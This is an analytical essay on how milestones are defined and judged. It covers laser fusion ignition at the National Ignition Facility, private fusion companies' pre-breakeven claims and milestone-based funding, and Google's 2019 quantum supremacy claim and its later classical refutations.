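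Passing all nine tests is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because most of the tests rely on the same few estimates of the hot spot's temperature, pressure and size. The tests also differ in strictness. The February shot and another in March 2021 passed one of the nine with a probability of 100%, though nobody claims that either ignited. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues acknowledge that some of the formulas leave out the loss from expansion and so can't distinguish ignition from a burning plasma. The size of the margin on the stricter tests and the change in the plasma are better evidence. Between February and August, the hot spot's pressure rose by about 60%, its temperature nearly doubled, and the share of fuel burned rose from under 0.3% to 1.9%.

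### Which definition should count

Hurricane, who wrote most of the 2022 paper, told Cartlidge that the physics definition is the one that counts. He called breakeven "the next public relations event", though he still wanted to reach it.

He argues that the fuel changes physically when self-heating takes over, not when the gain reaches 1. The same implosion in a more efficient cylinder would need less laser energy, which would raise the gain without changing the plasma. The August shot released more energy than the 1 MJ in the Academies' worked example, but it missed a gain of 1 because its laser pulse was nearly twice as large as the one in the example.

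Wurzel and Hsu's charts give him some support. They plot laser experiments by density, temperature and duration only up to August 2021. Beyond ignition, the product of the three is no longer a guide to performance, because a stronger burn blows the fuel apart sooner, so the product falls as the yield rises. Something had evidently changed by August 2021, but this also means that the later shots can be ranked by gain and not by a Lawson-type measure.

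The first argument for the 1997 definition is that the other definition relies on models, as fuel gain does. Physicists have to use them to work out the pressure and heat of a hot spot a tenth of a millimetre wide. They had not agreed on a formula either. According to *Theory of ignition and burn propagation in inertial fusion implosions*, the field had no long-standing, accepted physical definition of ignition. Hurricane had devised one of the nine formulations and Lindl, also on the Livermore team, had devised another, though Hurricane published his before the August shot.

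Who chose the test, and when, is more important. An outside panel set the 1997 threshold before the laser was built, and Livermore was still using that threshold to judge its results in early 2022. Claiming ignition by another definition a few months later, after falling 28% short of the threshold, looks like relaxing the standard, even if the physics is sound. The appeal to Lawson is also awkward because his own threshold was a gain.

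The physics claim seems right as physics, but it needed to qualify the word "ignition", which the funder had been using on its own to mean something else. Wurzel and Hsu make the distinction by saying that the August 2021 experiment achieved "hot-spot ignition" and the December 2022 experiment achieved ignition by the Academies' definition. *Present understanding of ignition and gain*, a later paper led by Livermore, also lists ignition and scientific breakeven as separate milestones.

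### The failed repeats

Hurricane and some colleagues wanted to repeat the August shot, but management was less keen. Mark Herrmann, then a deputy director at Livermore, told Cartlidge that the hundred or so scientists on the programme held "a large variety of opinions". Because resources and capsules from the same batch were limited, management settled on three repeats, though Hurricane remembers four. The repeats took place over about three months, and their yields ranged from less than a fifth to about half that of the August shot.

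The leading explanation was tiny voids and pits in the diamond. As the capsule implodes, these defects grow and push carbon into the hot spot, where it radiates heat away. Hurricane said the capsule makers did not fully understand the coating process and compared it to baking bread, which comes out differently each time.

Neither the original shot nor the repeats achieved ignition under the 1997 definition. That definition is clear but crude, because it puts a gain of 0.72 in the same class as the 0.0014 of 2012. Whether the repeats met the physics definition is unclear. Hurricane said that they met some formulations of the Lawson criterion and that the difference was "not as binary as people have been portraying". Nobody had decided in advance which formulation to use, or how many a shot had to meet.

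Neither definition requires a repeat, and whether one success is enough depends on what people want to conclude from it. One well-measured shot is enough to support what Abu-Shawareb and colleagues concluded, which is that the ignition threshold is real and that a laboratory plasma can cross it. The scatter in yield between shots also fits their account, since a small flaw in a capsule should change the yield a lot near the threshold. But one success in four or five shots is poor evidence that the facility could ignite fuel on demand, and they conceded that their design did not yet have any margin.

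### December 2022 and after

The team responded by increasing the laser energy by about 7% and making the diamond shell about 10% thicker, and the shot of 5 December 2022 passed breakeven. Herrmann (2023), in *Achieving Fusion Ignition on the National Ignition Facility*, claimed ignition with an asterisk that pointed to the 1997 definition. Annie Kritcher, the shot's lead designer, told physicists that the shot "now meets all definitions" (Kritcher (2023), in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*).

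This success was also a single shot at first, with a capsule the team knew was flawed. The second shot above breakeven came almost eight months later, with a better capsule. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) counts eight such shots by late May 2025, five of which are in the table.

| Shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion yield (MJ) | Scientific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
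| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.54 |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| February 2024 | about 2.2 | 5.2 | about 2.4 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.13 |

The two shots of 2025 used a new diamond capsule. The diamond contains a little tungsten, which keeps hard x-rays from heating the fuel too early. In earlier capsules, the tungsten sat in a layer with sharp edges, and simulations showed that these edges caused the shell and fuel to mix. In the new capsules, the tungsten concentration rises and falls gradually. A Russian news report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (November 2026), says that this change raised the neutron yield to as much as 2.2 times that of the closest comparable shot.

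Results still vary a good deal from shot to shot. April's shot retested February's design and released 72% more energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) attributes the difference to a better-made target and better laser delivery. Vincent Tang, who runs the directorate that includes the facility, told a users' meeting in February 2026 that ignition shots are "never going to be easy" (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026).

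The laser's optics have also been damaged, which forced a temporary limit of 1.9 MJ, about the energy of the August 2021 shot, according to *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026). Repairs were due to restore 2.05 MJ later in 2026. An upgrade planned for 2032 would raise the laser energy to 2.6 MJ. Brunton and Lindl, whose team reviewed the facility's progress in 2026, both expect the upgrade to allow yields above 30 MJ. Lindl credits the gains so far to better models, diagnostics and capsules, and to more laser energy, according to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026).

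### Weapons and power

The facility's main purpose is stockpile stewardship, for which the yield matters more than the two definitions. Weapons scientists want intense bursts of neutrons and x-rays to fire at materials, and they exposed samples to neutrons from the December 2022 shot. Brunton reports that they have since used an igniting shot to help certify that the W87-1, a new American warhead, can survive such conditions.

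In the summer of 2025, a team led by Los Alamos National Laboratory cut windows into the metal cylinder to let x-rays out onto test materials. The windows leaked energy, which could have spoiled the implosion, but Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026) reports a yield of 2.4 MJ, more than the laser's maximum output. Because the experiment ignited despite the windows, it had some margin, which the August 2021 design lacked.

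The laser's ability to ignite fuel is no longer in doubt. Stockpile stewardship would still benefit from more energy output, and Michael Campbell, who led the facility's construction until 1999, called ignition "necessary but not sufficient" for stewardship. Livermore hopes to have a successor facility in the 2040s with yields above 200 MJ.

The results settle less about power generation. Wurzel and Hsu think a commercial laser plant probably has to ignite its fuel, whereas a magnetic one may not have to, so laser fusion has achieved something it probably needed. It remains far from the gain a plant would need. The best shots burn nearly 12% of their fuel, and Abu-Shawareb and colleagues expect even the most efficient implosions to burn only a few tens of percent before the fuel flies apart. Burning a quarter of the same fuel would about double the record gain, to between 8 and 9. Campbell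 told Cartlidge that commercial gains of 50 to 100 would probably require lasers that strike the capsule directly, which is more efficient but harder to do evenly. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, guessed in December 2022 that a few decades of research could enable engineers to build a plant.

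## What fusion companies claim before breakeven

Private companies promise a fusion plant much sooner than Budil did. Helion Energy wants to start running one in 2028, and General Fusion and Pacific Fusion are aiming for about 2035. Fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026). None of these companies has reached scientific breakeven, so for now they have to win investors over with a hot plasma, a working component or a forecast.

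### Why temperature is different

The usual yardstick short of breakeven is the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time, n · T · τ. To see where it comes from, compare the fusion energy a deuterium-tritium plasma releases during τ with the heat it contains, which is 3 · n · T per unit of volume:

(¼ · n² · ⟨σv⟩ · E · τ) / (3 · n · T) = (n · T · τ) · ⟨σv⟩ · E / (12 · T²)

Physicists give temperatures in keV, and 1 keV is about 12 million degrees. Between roughly 10 and 20 keV, the fusion reactivity ⟨σv⟩ rises almost in proportion to T², so the ratio of the two is nearly constant. The triple product is therefore a good guide by itself in that range, but it can mislead badly outside it.

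Wurzel and Hsu therefore warn that density and confinement time are interchangeable but that temperature isn't interchangeable with either. Their example is MagLIF, a Sandia National Laboratories experiment that passes a huge current through a small metal tube of deuterium. The current's magnetic field crushes the tube. One shot had a triple product above 10²¹ keV s/m³, higher than any tokamak's. On Wurzel and Hsu's chart of records, it falls on the line for a gain of 1. But they drew that line for a plasma at about 20 keV, and the MagLIF plasma reached only 2.6 keV.

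At 2.6 keV, ⟨σv⟩/T² is about a seventh of its value at 20 keV, based on standard reaction rates. Radiation is a worse problem, because even with tritium in the fuel, a plasma that cool would lose about 20% more energy as x-rays than its fusion reactions released. At a gain of 1, the outside heating equals the fusion energy and alpha particles add another fifth of that amount, so the x-rays alone would use up all the heat, and even perfect insulation would not have taken this plasma past breakeven.

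### Two temperature records

Polaris, a prototype built by Helion in Washington state, squeezes plasma with magnetic fields in short pulses. In February 2026 Helion announced that Polaris had reached 150 million degrees, or 13 keV. It had also fused deuterium with tritium, which the company called a first for a private machine.

Two outsiders backed the claim in POWER's *Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment*. Ryan McBride, a plasma physicist at the University of Michigan, said he had reviewed diagnostic data and seen evidence of both results. Jean Paul Allain, who heads the Department of Energy's fusion science office, had also seen data. Their support is better evidence than the company's word alone. But Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, points out that Helion generally shares much less about its research than its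 competitors do. Most physicists therefore can't check the claim.

Neither result shows much about gain. Any sufficiently hot mixture of deuterium and tritium produces some neutrons, so "measurable" fusion is a low threshold. The temperature is a record only among private companies, since TFTR's plasma was more than three times as hot in 1995. POWER gives no density, confinement time or energy yield for Polaris.

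Those missing numbers can matter a lot. Tokamak Energy, a British company, reached 9.6 keV in its ST40 machine and published enough other data for Wurzel and Hsu to calculate the rest. The plasma held its heat for 12 milliseconds, and the triple product was 6.3 × 10¹⁸ keV s/m³. That is about a seventieth of the minimum for a fuel gain of 1, even though ST40's temperature was not far below Helion's.

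General Fusion claims a much cooler plasma but has documented its claim far better. Its LM26 machine, in Canada, holds a deuterium plasma inside a lithium cylinder 1.76 metres across. Magnetic coils drive the cylinder inwards over about three milliseconds, squeezing and heating the plasma. On 8 October 2026, General Fusion (2026) announced that the plasma had passed 1 keV, in a measurement made with the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), Britain's national fusion laboratory.

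Carle, Edwards and colleagues (2026) measured the temperature of the plasma's electrons in *Thomson Scattering Measurement of 1 keV Electron Temperature on Lawson Machine 26*. They fired laser pulses through the plasma and measured how far the electrons spread the light's wavelength, which increases with temperature. They timed eight pulses to follow the compression. The seventh gave 1,090 ± 40 eV (1.09 keV), but the eighth hit the lithium wall, and stray light spoiled the reading. Howard, Krotez and colleagues (2026), in *Compressional heating above 1 keV on the LM26 magnetized target fusion machine*, used x-rays to follow the temperature a little further, to a peak of 1,180 ± 65 eV.

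The agreement between the two methods makes the result convincing, although it had not yet been peer reviewed. UKAEA had a smaller role than readers of the announcement might assume. It built the instrument that analysed the scattered light, and one of its physicists co-wrote the laser paper. Everyone who wrote the broader paper on the plasma works for General Fusion.

More importantly, these are electron temperatures, and it is the nuclei that fuse. Howard and colleagues inferred from the number of neutrons that the deuterium had reached only 459 ± 33 eV, less than half the headline figure. That error range covers only the counting statistics, not uncertainty about the plasma's density and purity. By their best estimate, the compression produced fewer than two million neutrons, or about two millionths of a joule of fusion energy. After the peak, the temperature fell sharply as the plasma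 became unstable and extra particles apparently got in. The confinement times they report, about 6 milliseconds, are for the start of the compression, so they can't be used to calculate a triple product for the hottest moment.

It was still an advance on the problem that had held the company back. Compressing a plasma heats it only if the compression is faster than the heat loss. In an earlier General Fusion experiment that Wurzel and Hsu describe, the electrons lost their heat in about 50 microseconds while the compression took 139, and the electrons got no hotter. In LM26, the heat initially lasted longer than the compression, and the electron temperature rose more than fivefold.

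General Fusion also set its target in advance. In June it reported 0.72 keV and named an electron temperature of 1 keV as the next major milestone. It has been less careful with its later targets. Its *LM26 program* lists 10 keV and then the full Lawson criterion, without specifying whether the 10 keV applies to electrons or nuclei. If the nuclei remain cooler than the electrons, as they were in October, 10 keV will be harder to reach for nuclei than for electrons.

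UKAEA's chief executive, Dennis Whyte, compared General Fusion's result to one from 1969, when British scientists visited a Soviet tokamak and used the same laser technique to confirm electrons at 1 keV. That confirmation helped make the tokamak the standard design. The comparison also shows that General Fusion has reached, with a different approach to fusion, an electron temperature that tokamaks reached 57 years ago.

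### Two forecasts of gain

Pacific Fusion, a Californian company founded in 2023, plans to develop MagLIF's approach with a more powerful and efficient machine. It promises that by 2030 it will reach "net facility gain", which it defines as releasing more fusion energy than the machine initially stores. *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (Meezan, 2025) describes a design that stores 80 MJ in capacitors, delivers more than 10 MJ to the target and releases more than 100 MJ of fusion energy. With 10 MJ delivered and 100 MJ released, the scientific gain would be 10 and the net facility gain 1.25.

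Pacific Fusion's test is much harder to pass than scientific breakeven because it counts losses that a laser laboratory can leave out, and the company deserves credit for including them. By this measure, the National Ignition Facility's record shot had a gain of only 0.02 to 0.03.

However, the term "net facility gain" sounds broader than what it measures. It counts only the energy stored in the capacitors as input, which excludes losses in charging them and the electricity used elsewhere on the site. It also counts fusion energy as heat, before any conversion to electricity. Turbines at 40% efficiency would turn 100 MJ of heat into 40 MJ of electricity, half of what the machine had stored. Pacific Fusion's own *Clarity and transparency on the path to fusion energy* says that producing net electricity requires a net facility gain of about 3 to 4. NEI Magazine, a trade journal, nevertheless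 described the machine as meant to make up for all the energy lost in power conversion and system operations.

Pacific Fusion first cites as evidence the MagLIF shot with the high triple product, which it counts as "scientific proof of concept" already achieved. The shot shows that magnetic compression can produce a dense plasma that lasts long enough, but not yet one that is hot enough. The company correctly says that fuel must also pass a minimum temperature, but it gives the requirement for scientific gain as a triple product above about 10¹⁹ keV s/m³ at more than 1 keV, which can't be right. Alcator C, an American tokamak, exceeded both figures in 1984, 38 years before any experiment reached a gain of 1. At 1 keV, a deuterium-tritium plasma radiates about a hundred times the energy its fusion releases. The error may be a slip, but it appears in a letter meant to help outsiders tell hype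 from progress.

The rest of the case depends on simulations. In Sandia's simulations, the fuel ignites at a current of 40 to 50 million amperes, and net facility gain occurs below 60 million. Pacific Fusion says that the same simulation approach accurately predicted ignition at the National Ignition Facility, but the record there is mixed because the facility's first shots fell far short of their simulations. *Validating the path to fusion ignition* (Ellison, 2025) describes four peer-reviewed papers, one of which checks the company's own code for its approach. Publishing them lets others look for mistakes, but no experiment has tested the codes at the currents the new machine needs.

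Commonwealth Fusion Systems, in Massachusetts, makes the more modest prediction that SPARC, a tokamak due to start running within months of August 2026, will exceed a scientific gain of 1. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post on the company's blog, sets out the argument. SPARC's designers are aiming for a gain above 10, so the machine could perform several times worse than planned and still exceed 1. Operators could also reach that level by running the magnets at full strength with a less demanding plasma, or by running weaker magnets with a hotter plasma edge.

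SPARC's projected conditions support this. Wurzel and Hsu list a density of 4 × 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, a temperature of 20 keV and a confinement time of 0.77 seconds. Their product, the triple product, is about 6 × 10²¹ keV s/m³, nearly eight times the tokamak record, and it is a fair guide at this temperature. SPARC relies on unusually strong superconducting magnets to hold such a dense plasma. Shankland reports that reviewers of the early design worried most about those magnets, and that 13 of the magnets have now performed almost identically in tests.

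Magnet tests don't directly show how the plasma will behave, and the claim that every knowledgeable reviewer expected success comes from Commonwealth Fusion Systems' own chief science officer. Still, the company's forecast looks like the strongest of the group, because it extrapolates from decades of tokamak results and leaves a wide margin. Its weak point is the phrase "net fusion energy", which the company uses for a gain that leaves out the power for magnets and cooling. Proxima Fusion, a German competitor, objects to such language in *Talking about Q greater than 1* because people often misunderstand "net energy". Commonwealth Fusion Systems should announce before the attempt whether it will subtract the power that warms the plasma up, as researchers at JET did.

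### How Helion's promise changed

Helion made its first public promise in 2014, when the start-up investor Y Combinator backed the company and chief executive David Kirtley said it could build a reactor that broke even on energy in three years. The entries for 2015 and 2018 below are less certain than the others because they come from press quotations that a Reddit user collected and SNS's *Profile on* (2025) reprinted.

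| Year of statement | Promise | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A reactor that breaks even on energy | 2017 |
| 2015 | Net energy gain, then a 50-megawatt pilot plant | 2017, then 2019 |
| 2018 | Breakeven | 2021 |
| 2021 | Net electricity from Polaris | As soon as 2024 |
| 2025 | Electricity for Microsoft from Orion, the first commercial plant | 2028 |
| 2026 | "Initial operations" at Orion, then full power | 2028, then 2029 or 2030 |

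In 2026, Helion changed both what it promised and when it would deliver it, Neuhauser reported that September. Its website had said that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028, but now said only that the plant would "begin initial operations", without defining the phrase. A Helion executive told a conference that the plant would certainly not reach its full 50 megawatts that year. Helion had never promised full output from the first day, since the older text allowed for a ramp-up period. But as late as February, Kirtley had told POWER that the company was focused on getting reliable power onto the grid by 2028.

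The goal for Polaris changed more. Helion replaced "net electricity" with "demonstrating electricity from fusion", a goal a machine could meet while consuming far more electricity than it produced. Helion said it made the change because net electricity "was not well defined within the fusion industry" and had caused confusion.

This is partly right, because anyone claiming net electricity has to decide whether to count only the energy used for the pulse or also the energy used for pumps and cooling. But Helion could have specified what it was counting and kept the goal of net electricity. Instead, after the original date had passed, it chose a goal that any amount of fusion electricity would satisfy, which does not clear up the confusion.

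Helion's new goal of net electricity is also awkward to verify. Its design is meant to reach that goal without scientific breakeven by recovering most of the electricity put into each pulse. Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* assumes 95% recovery. Plasma physicist Troy Carter said in Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* that this rate would be a real advantage if the company can achieve it. Helion's Polaris machine can store 50 MJ per pulse, so fusion would have to supply the missing 2.5 MJ at 95% recovery, or 10 MJ at 80%.

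Most of the electricity coming out would therefore be electricity that had gone in. A 1% error in measuring it would be about 0.5 MJ, enough to hide a small contribution from fusion or make one appear where there was none. According to Helion's *Contact us*, the company tracks the energy with its own custom diagnostics. An outside check would be more useful here than it was for the temperature.

Two physicists doubt that Helion's approach can work. According to Neuhauser, Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to cover its losses, and Karl Lackner questioned whether the nuclei in a power plant could stay much hotter than the electrons. Helion replies that it recovers energy more efficiently than older estimates assume, and that it can finish each pulse before the nuclei cool. A published measurement of the recovery rate would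 resolve part of this disagreement.

### Payment by milestone

Investors kept funding Helion as its target dates moved, adding $465 million in June 2026. The Department of Energy tries to tie money more closely to results through its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program. In 2023 it chose eight companies for the program, with $46 million for the first 18 months. The department negotiates milestones with each company and pays only after confirming that the company has met them.

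Regan (2025), the president of Pacific Fusion, asked Congress in *Written Testimony of Will Regan, Ph.D* to complete the programme. He credited similar partnerships with restoring American leadership in space. Pacific Fusion has a private version, in which investors committed about $1 billion at the start and release it as the company meets agreed milestones. Keith LeChien, its chief technology officer, told POWER in June 2026 that the company had met the first two sets of milestones and that meeting the last set would release the remaining money.

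This arrangement should make companies more careful about what they claim. The two sides have to write down what counts before the work starts, and the payer can ask for data that the public never sees. The company also can't change a funding agreement alone, as it can when it removes an inconvenient phrase from its website. LeChien adds that because the whole sum is committed, the company can order slow-to-build parts early, which it couldn't do if it had to raise new money after each success.

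A company and its funder may both prefer milestones that the company will probably meet, because the company needs the cash and the funder, having picked the company, would like to report success. Pacific Fusion met its first two sets of milestones before its own machine had compressed any fuel. The result it announced in June was an electrical pulse of more than 440 gigawatts from a prototype about a third the size of one module, and the full machine needs 156 modules. LeChien did not tell POWER what the milestones were, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they were.

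Contracts can also be worded as loosely as press releases. According to the Helion executive, the company's agreement with Microsoft requires Orion to "be connected to the grid and begin operations" by the end of 2028. Neuhauser could not establish whether that includes supplying electricity.

An early engineering milestone can still be worth paying for if it tests what people doubt most. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' first large magnet was such a test, because a failure would have ruined the case for SPARC. The company raised $1.8 billion after the magnet worked in 2021. Pacific Fusion's modules are also an engineering problem, and it makes sense to build them first because no experiment can happen without them. But even if they all work, the fuel may not get hot enough, and investors will learn whether it does only after they have paid for most of the machine.

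## Quantum supremacy and improving classical computers

Quantum supremacy means beating ordinary computers, so it gets harder to achieve as those computers and their programs improve, whereas scientific breakeven always means a gain of 1. In October 2019, Google claimed that its quantum processor had finished in 200 seconds a task that would take a leading supercomputer 10,000 years. Within five years, researchers had done the task on ordinary processors in less time than Google's chip needed.

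### A milestone without a use

The physicist John Preskill coined the term "quantum supremacy" in a talk in October 2011, according to *The Road to Quantum Computational Supremacy* (2017). He published it in *Quantum computing and the entanglement frontier* (2012), where he looked forward to performing tasks with controlled quantum systems "going beyond what can be achieved with ordinary digital computers". In *Why I Called It 'Quantum Supremacy'* (2019), he added that the term applied "regardless of whether those tasks are useful".

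Leaving usefulness out made sense, because in 2012 nobody knew whether people could control a large quantum system. Preskill asked whether doing so was merely very hard, in which case a few decades of work might be enough, or "ridiculously hard". Performing any task beyond ordinary computers, even a useless one, would help answer this question. If quantum supremacy proved unattainable, he thought the reason might be an undiscovered law of physics. LaRose notes that a successful experiment would also be evidence against the belief, held by many computer scientists, that an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any physical process.

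The available quantum computers also could not perform useful tasks. Preskill (2012) named an algorithm with a very large speed advantage as one route to supremacy, but expected that others might work sooner. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026) explains that the machines were far too small and noisy to run the well-known quantum algorithms, so researchers looked for the smallest and most noise-tolerant task that would still be infeasible for an ordinary computer. Google Research's *The Question of Quantum Supremacy* described the goal as finding the smallest task that is prohibitively hard for "today's classical computers".

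### Random circuit sampling

The task they settled on was random circuit sampling, which works as follows.

1. A program draws a circuit at random. Each layer, or cycle, applies a randomly chosen gate to every qubit and then two-qubit gates to pairs of neighbours.
2. The quantum computer sets all n qubits to 0, runs the circuit and reads the qubits. This gives a string z of n zeros and ones.
3. The quantum computer repeats this many times with the same circuit and collects a string each time.
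4. For each string, an ordinary computer calculates p(z), the probability that a perfect quantum computer would have produced it.
5. The researchers average these probabilities, written E[p(z)], and calculate

F = 2ⁿ · E[p(z)] − 1

There are 2ⁿ possible strings, so the average string has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. A machine that produces pure noise picks every string equally often, so E[p(z)] is 1/2ⁿ and F is 0. A perfect machine picks likely strings more often than unlikely ones. In a random circuit, the contributions to some strings cancel and those to others add up, so 2ⁿ · p(z) follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, which means most strings are less likely than average and a few are several times more likely. If x stands for 2ⁿ · p(z), the average of x over a perfect machine's output is ∫ x² · e⁻ˣ dx = 2, so F is 1. A machine that works correctly 30% of the time and otherwise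 produces noise would get 0.3. Physicists call F the linear cross-entropy benchmark and use it to estimate fidelity.

Establishing a low score takes a lot of data. When the output is mostly noise, the values of 2ⁿ · p(z) have a standard deviation of about 1, so the standard error of F after N strings is about 1/√N. For a million strings that is 0.001. If the true fidelity is 0.002, as Google estimated in 2019, the expected score is only two standard errors above zero, and pure noise would score at least that high about one time in 40. Reaching five standard errors would take 6.25 million strings, or about 21 minutes at the speed of Google's chip. Measuring F to within 10% would take 25 million. Google's figure of 200 seconds for a million strings is therefore better understood as a measure of the chip's speed, since a convincing experiment would take longer.

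### What Google measured and what it inferred

Google's 53-qubit, 20-cycle circuit, run on its Sycamore processor, contained 430 two-qubit gates and 1,113 one-qubit gates. Given the average gate errors and an error of about 4% for reading each qubit, multiplying the probabilities that each operation succeeds gives a fidelity of roughly 0.0013, in the same range as Google's estimate of 0.002.

The team could not calculate the score for this circuit directly, because that requires p(z), and a circuit whose probabilities an ordinary computer can work out cannot demonstrate supremacy. They instead measured smaller circuits, and full-size circuits with two-qubit gates removed along a line across the chip so that an ordinary computer could simulate the two sides separately. They then inferred the hard circuit's fidelity from these easier ones.

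In *My 5-minute quantum computing talk at the White House*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had suggested avoiding most of this problem by aiming for a "sweet spot" of 40 to 50 qubits, where checking the answer takes a lot of computation but is still possible. Google's experiment used 53 qubits, which made it more impressive but harder to check. Hangleiter reports, however, that researchers with better simulation methods have since calculated the score of the 2019 circuits, and that it agrees with the estimate within its error bars.

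The 10,000 years was also an inference, based on the team's estimate of how long Summit, then a state-of-the-art supercomputer, would take with the best methods they knew. According to *The Road to Quantum Computational Supremacy*, an experiment of this kind has to prove an upper bound and a lower bound. It must show that the quantum computer finishes within a certain time and that no ordinary computer can come close. Google could establish the upper bound by timing its quantum computer, but for the lower bound it could only say that the known methods were slow.

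*Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) concedes that a task impractical for classical computers at the time might become tractable in ten years, but it became tractable much sooner.

### The replies, estimated and completed

IBM, which had built its own 53-qubit processor, was able to reply two days before Google's paper came out because a copy had leaked from a NASA server in September. IBM's *On "quantum supremacy"* objected that Google had overlooked disk storage. Google had assumed that a full description of the 53 qubits would not fit in Summit's memory, so it had chosen a method that needs less memory but far more time. The description consists of 2⁵³ numbers, which take up 72 petabytes at eight bytes each. IBM proposed keeping part of the description on disk and estimated that the whole noise-free simulation would take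 at most 2.5 days. It concluded that Preskill's threshold "has not been met".

LaRose calls IBM's reply unsubstantiated because nobody carried out the simulation in the next five years. Even if IBM was right, the simulation would take 2.5 days, about 1,000 times as long as the quantum computer's 200 seconds. That would disprove supremacy if the word means that ordinary computers can't do the task, but not if it means only that they are much slower.

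Other groups soon produced their own estimates, and later some completed runs. The dates and figures below come from LaRose, except the 2.5-day figure, which is IBM's estimate.

| Date | Time | Hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 2.5 days | Summit, with disks | Estimate |
| February 2020 | 195 days | Summit | Estimate |
| March 2021 | 5 days | 60 graphics processors | Completed, but with related strings |
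| November 2021 | 15 hours | 512 graphics processors | Completed |
| June 2024 | 86.4 seconds, for three million strings | 1,432 graphics processors | Completed |

Every entry except IBM's uses the same basic method. They treat the circuit as a network of small tables of numbers, one for each gate, and combine the tables until only the desired probabilities remain. Combining them in a bad order creates huge intermediate tables, so much of the early progress came from finding better orders.

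Some early results were for easier versions of the task. In February 2020, a group simulated a circuit of similar size on a single processor core in under 48 hours, but with a simpler two-qubit gate than Google's. They couldn't match Google's fidelity with an equally complex gate. In May 2020, another group produced three million strings from a 14-cycle circuit in 264 seconds, which was faster than Sycamore. They estimated that 20 cycles would take 12 hours, but that assumed perfect hardware efficiency, and their actual run had achieved about 15%. In November 2021, a team using nearly 42 million processor cores on China's Sunway supercomputer took 276 seconds to produce one string, which is longer than Sycamore takes to produce a million.

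The five-day run of March 2021 had a different limitation. The researchers fixed 32 of the 53 bits and calculated the probabilities of all two million combinations of the other 21. Their strings got a high score, but all had the same values for those 32 bits, which would practically never happen with a quantum computer.

Pan, Chen and Zhang removed this limitation in the 15-hour run by exploiting Sycamore's noise. The chip's fidelity was only 0.002, so a simulation could be almost as inaccurate. They cut eight connections in the network, each of which halved the fidelity but greatly reduced the computation needed. Eight halvings give a fidelity of 1/256, or about 0.004. The run produced a million unrelated strings with a final fidelity of 0.0037, nearly twice Google's.

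LaRose grades claims of quantum advantage by the strongest reply to them. A claim is "challenged" if somebody has greatly reduced the classical computing time or raised doubts about part of the experiment. It is "weakly refuted" if a classical computer reasonably expected in the near future could probably simulate the experiment, and "refuted" if a classical computer has already done so faster than the quantum one. Google's claim was weakly refuted in November 2021, since a larger classical computer could probably have cut the 15-hour simulation to less than a minute.

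LaRose considers the claim refuted as of June 2024, when Zhao and colleagues reported the 86.4-second run. Sycamore would need 600 seconds for the same three million strings. The simulation used 13.7 kilowatt-hours, compared with an estimated 4.3 for cooling Sycamore.

This refutation matched Sycamore's score but probably not its fidelity. Zhao and colleagues divided the calculation into about 17 million pieces and carried out only 0.03% of them. With this method, the fidelity is roughly the fraction carried out, so theirs was probably about 0.0003. They then raised the score to Sycamore's 0.002 by keeping the strings that their calculation showed to be most likely. Matching the fidelity as well would have taken nearly seven times as much work, or a little under ten minutes, which is roughly a tie with Sycamore. But Zhao's team has also reported an unpublished 50-fold improvement, so the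 lower fidelity hardly rescues the 2019 claim.

LaRose credits Google with speeding up the refutation of its own claim by publishing the exact circuits and output strings, which gave other groups a specific target.

### The case that later experiments succeeded

Hangleiter, a theorist at Berkeley and ETH Zürich, informally asked other quantum computing researchers whether anyone had achieved quantum advantage, the term most of the field now prefers to "quantum supremacy". He expected the overwhelming majority to be convinced, but fewer than half were. Most of them seemed to have dismissed the idea after the simulations of Google's experiment, and did not know how many larger experiments had followed. His poll was anecdotal, so the exact share means little.

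He thinks the sceptics are wrong, and judges experiments by three criteria:

- The machine must be programmable and must solve a task that somebody specified beforehand.
- As the task gets larger, the classical computing time must grow disproportionately faster than the quantum time, ideally exponentially.
- No classical machine of the time can do the task at the size that the quantum computer did it.

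Google has since repeated the experiment with up to 70 qubits, and the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) with up to 83. Quantinuum, a company that uses charged atoms as qubits, has run experiments with 56 and then 98 qubits, with much lower error rates. As far as Hangleiter knows, nobody has simulated any of these experiments except the one from 2019, though simulating a 56-qubit USTC experiment from 2021 may be feasible. He leaves aside a rival approach that samples particles of light, because researchers have simulated all but one of the experiments that used it.

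The harder problem is defining what task a machine has completed when nearly all its output is noise. If the task is just to get a high score, a program can cheat. LaRose describes one that cuts Google's circuit in half and simulates each half separately. It takes about a second on one graphics processor and gets 12% of Sycamore's score, with hardly any fidelity to the full circuit.

Hangleiter and others have worked out that the score follows the fidelity closely, and so can be trusted, if the error per qubit in each cycle is below a certain constant divided by the number of qubits. Above that limit, the score stays fairly high while the fidelity collapses, which cheating programs exploit. Google's 2019 experiment was right at the limit, and its later ones were well below it.

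Real quantum computers also outscore the known cheating programs. On circuits like Google's and USTC's, each cycle lowers the best cheating program's score by a factor of e^0.4 to e^0.5, and the quantum computers' scores by a factor of e^0.2 to e^0.4. With values from the middle of each range, the quantum computer would score about 20 times higher after 20 cycles. If both scores fell by a factor of e^0.4 per cycle, it would have no lead.

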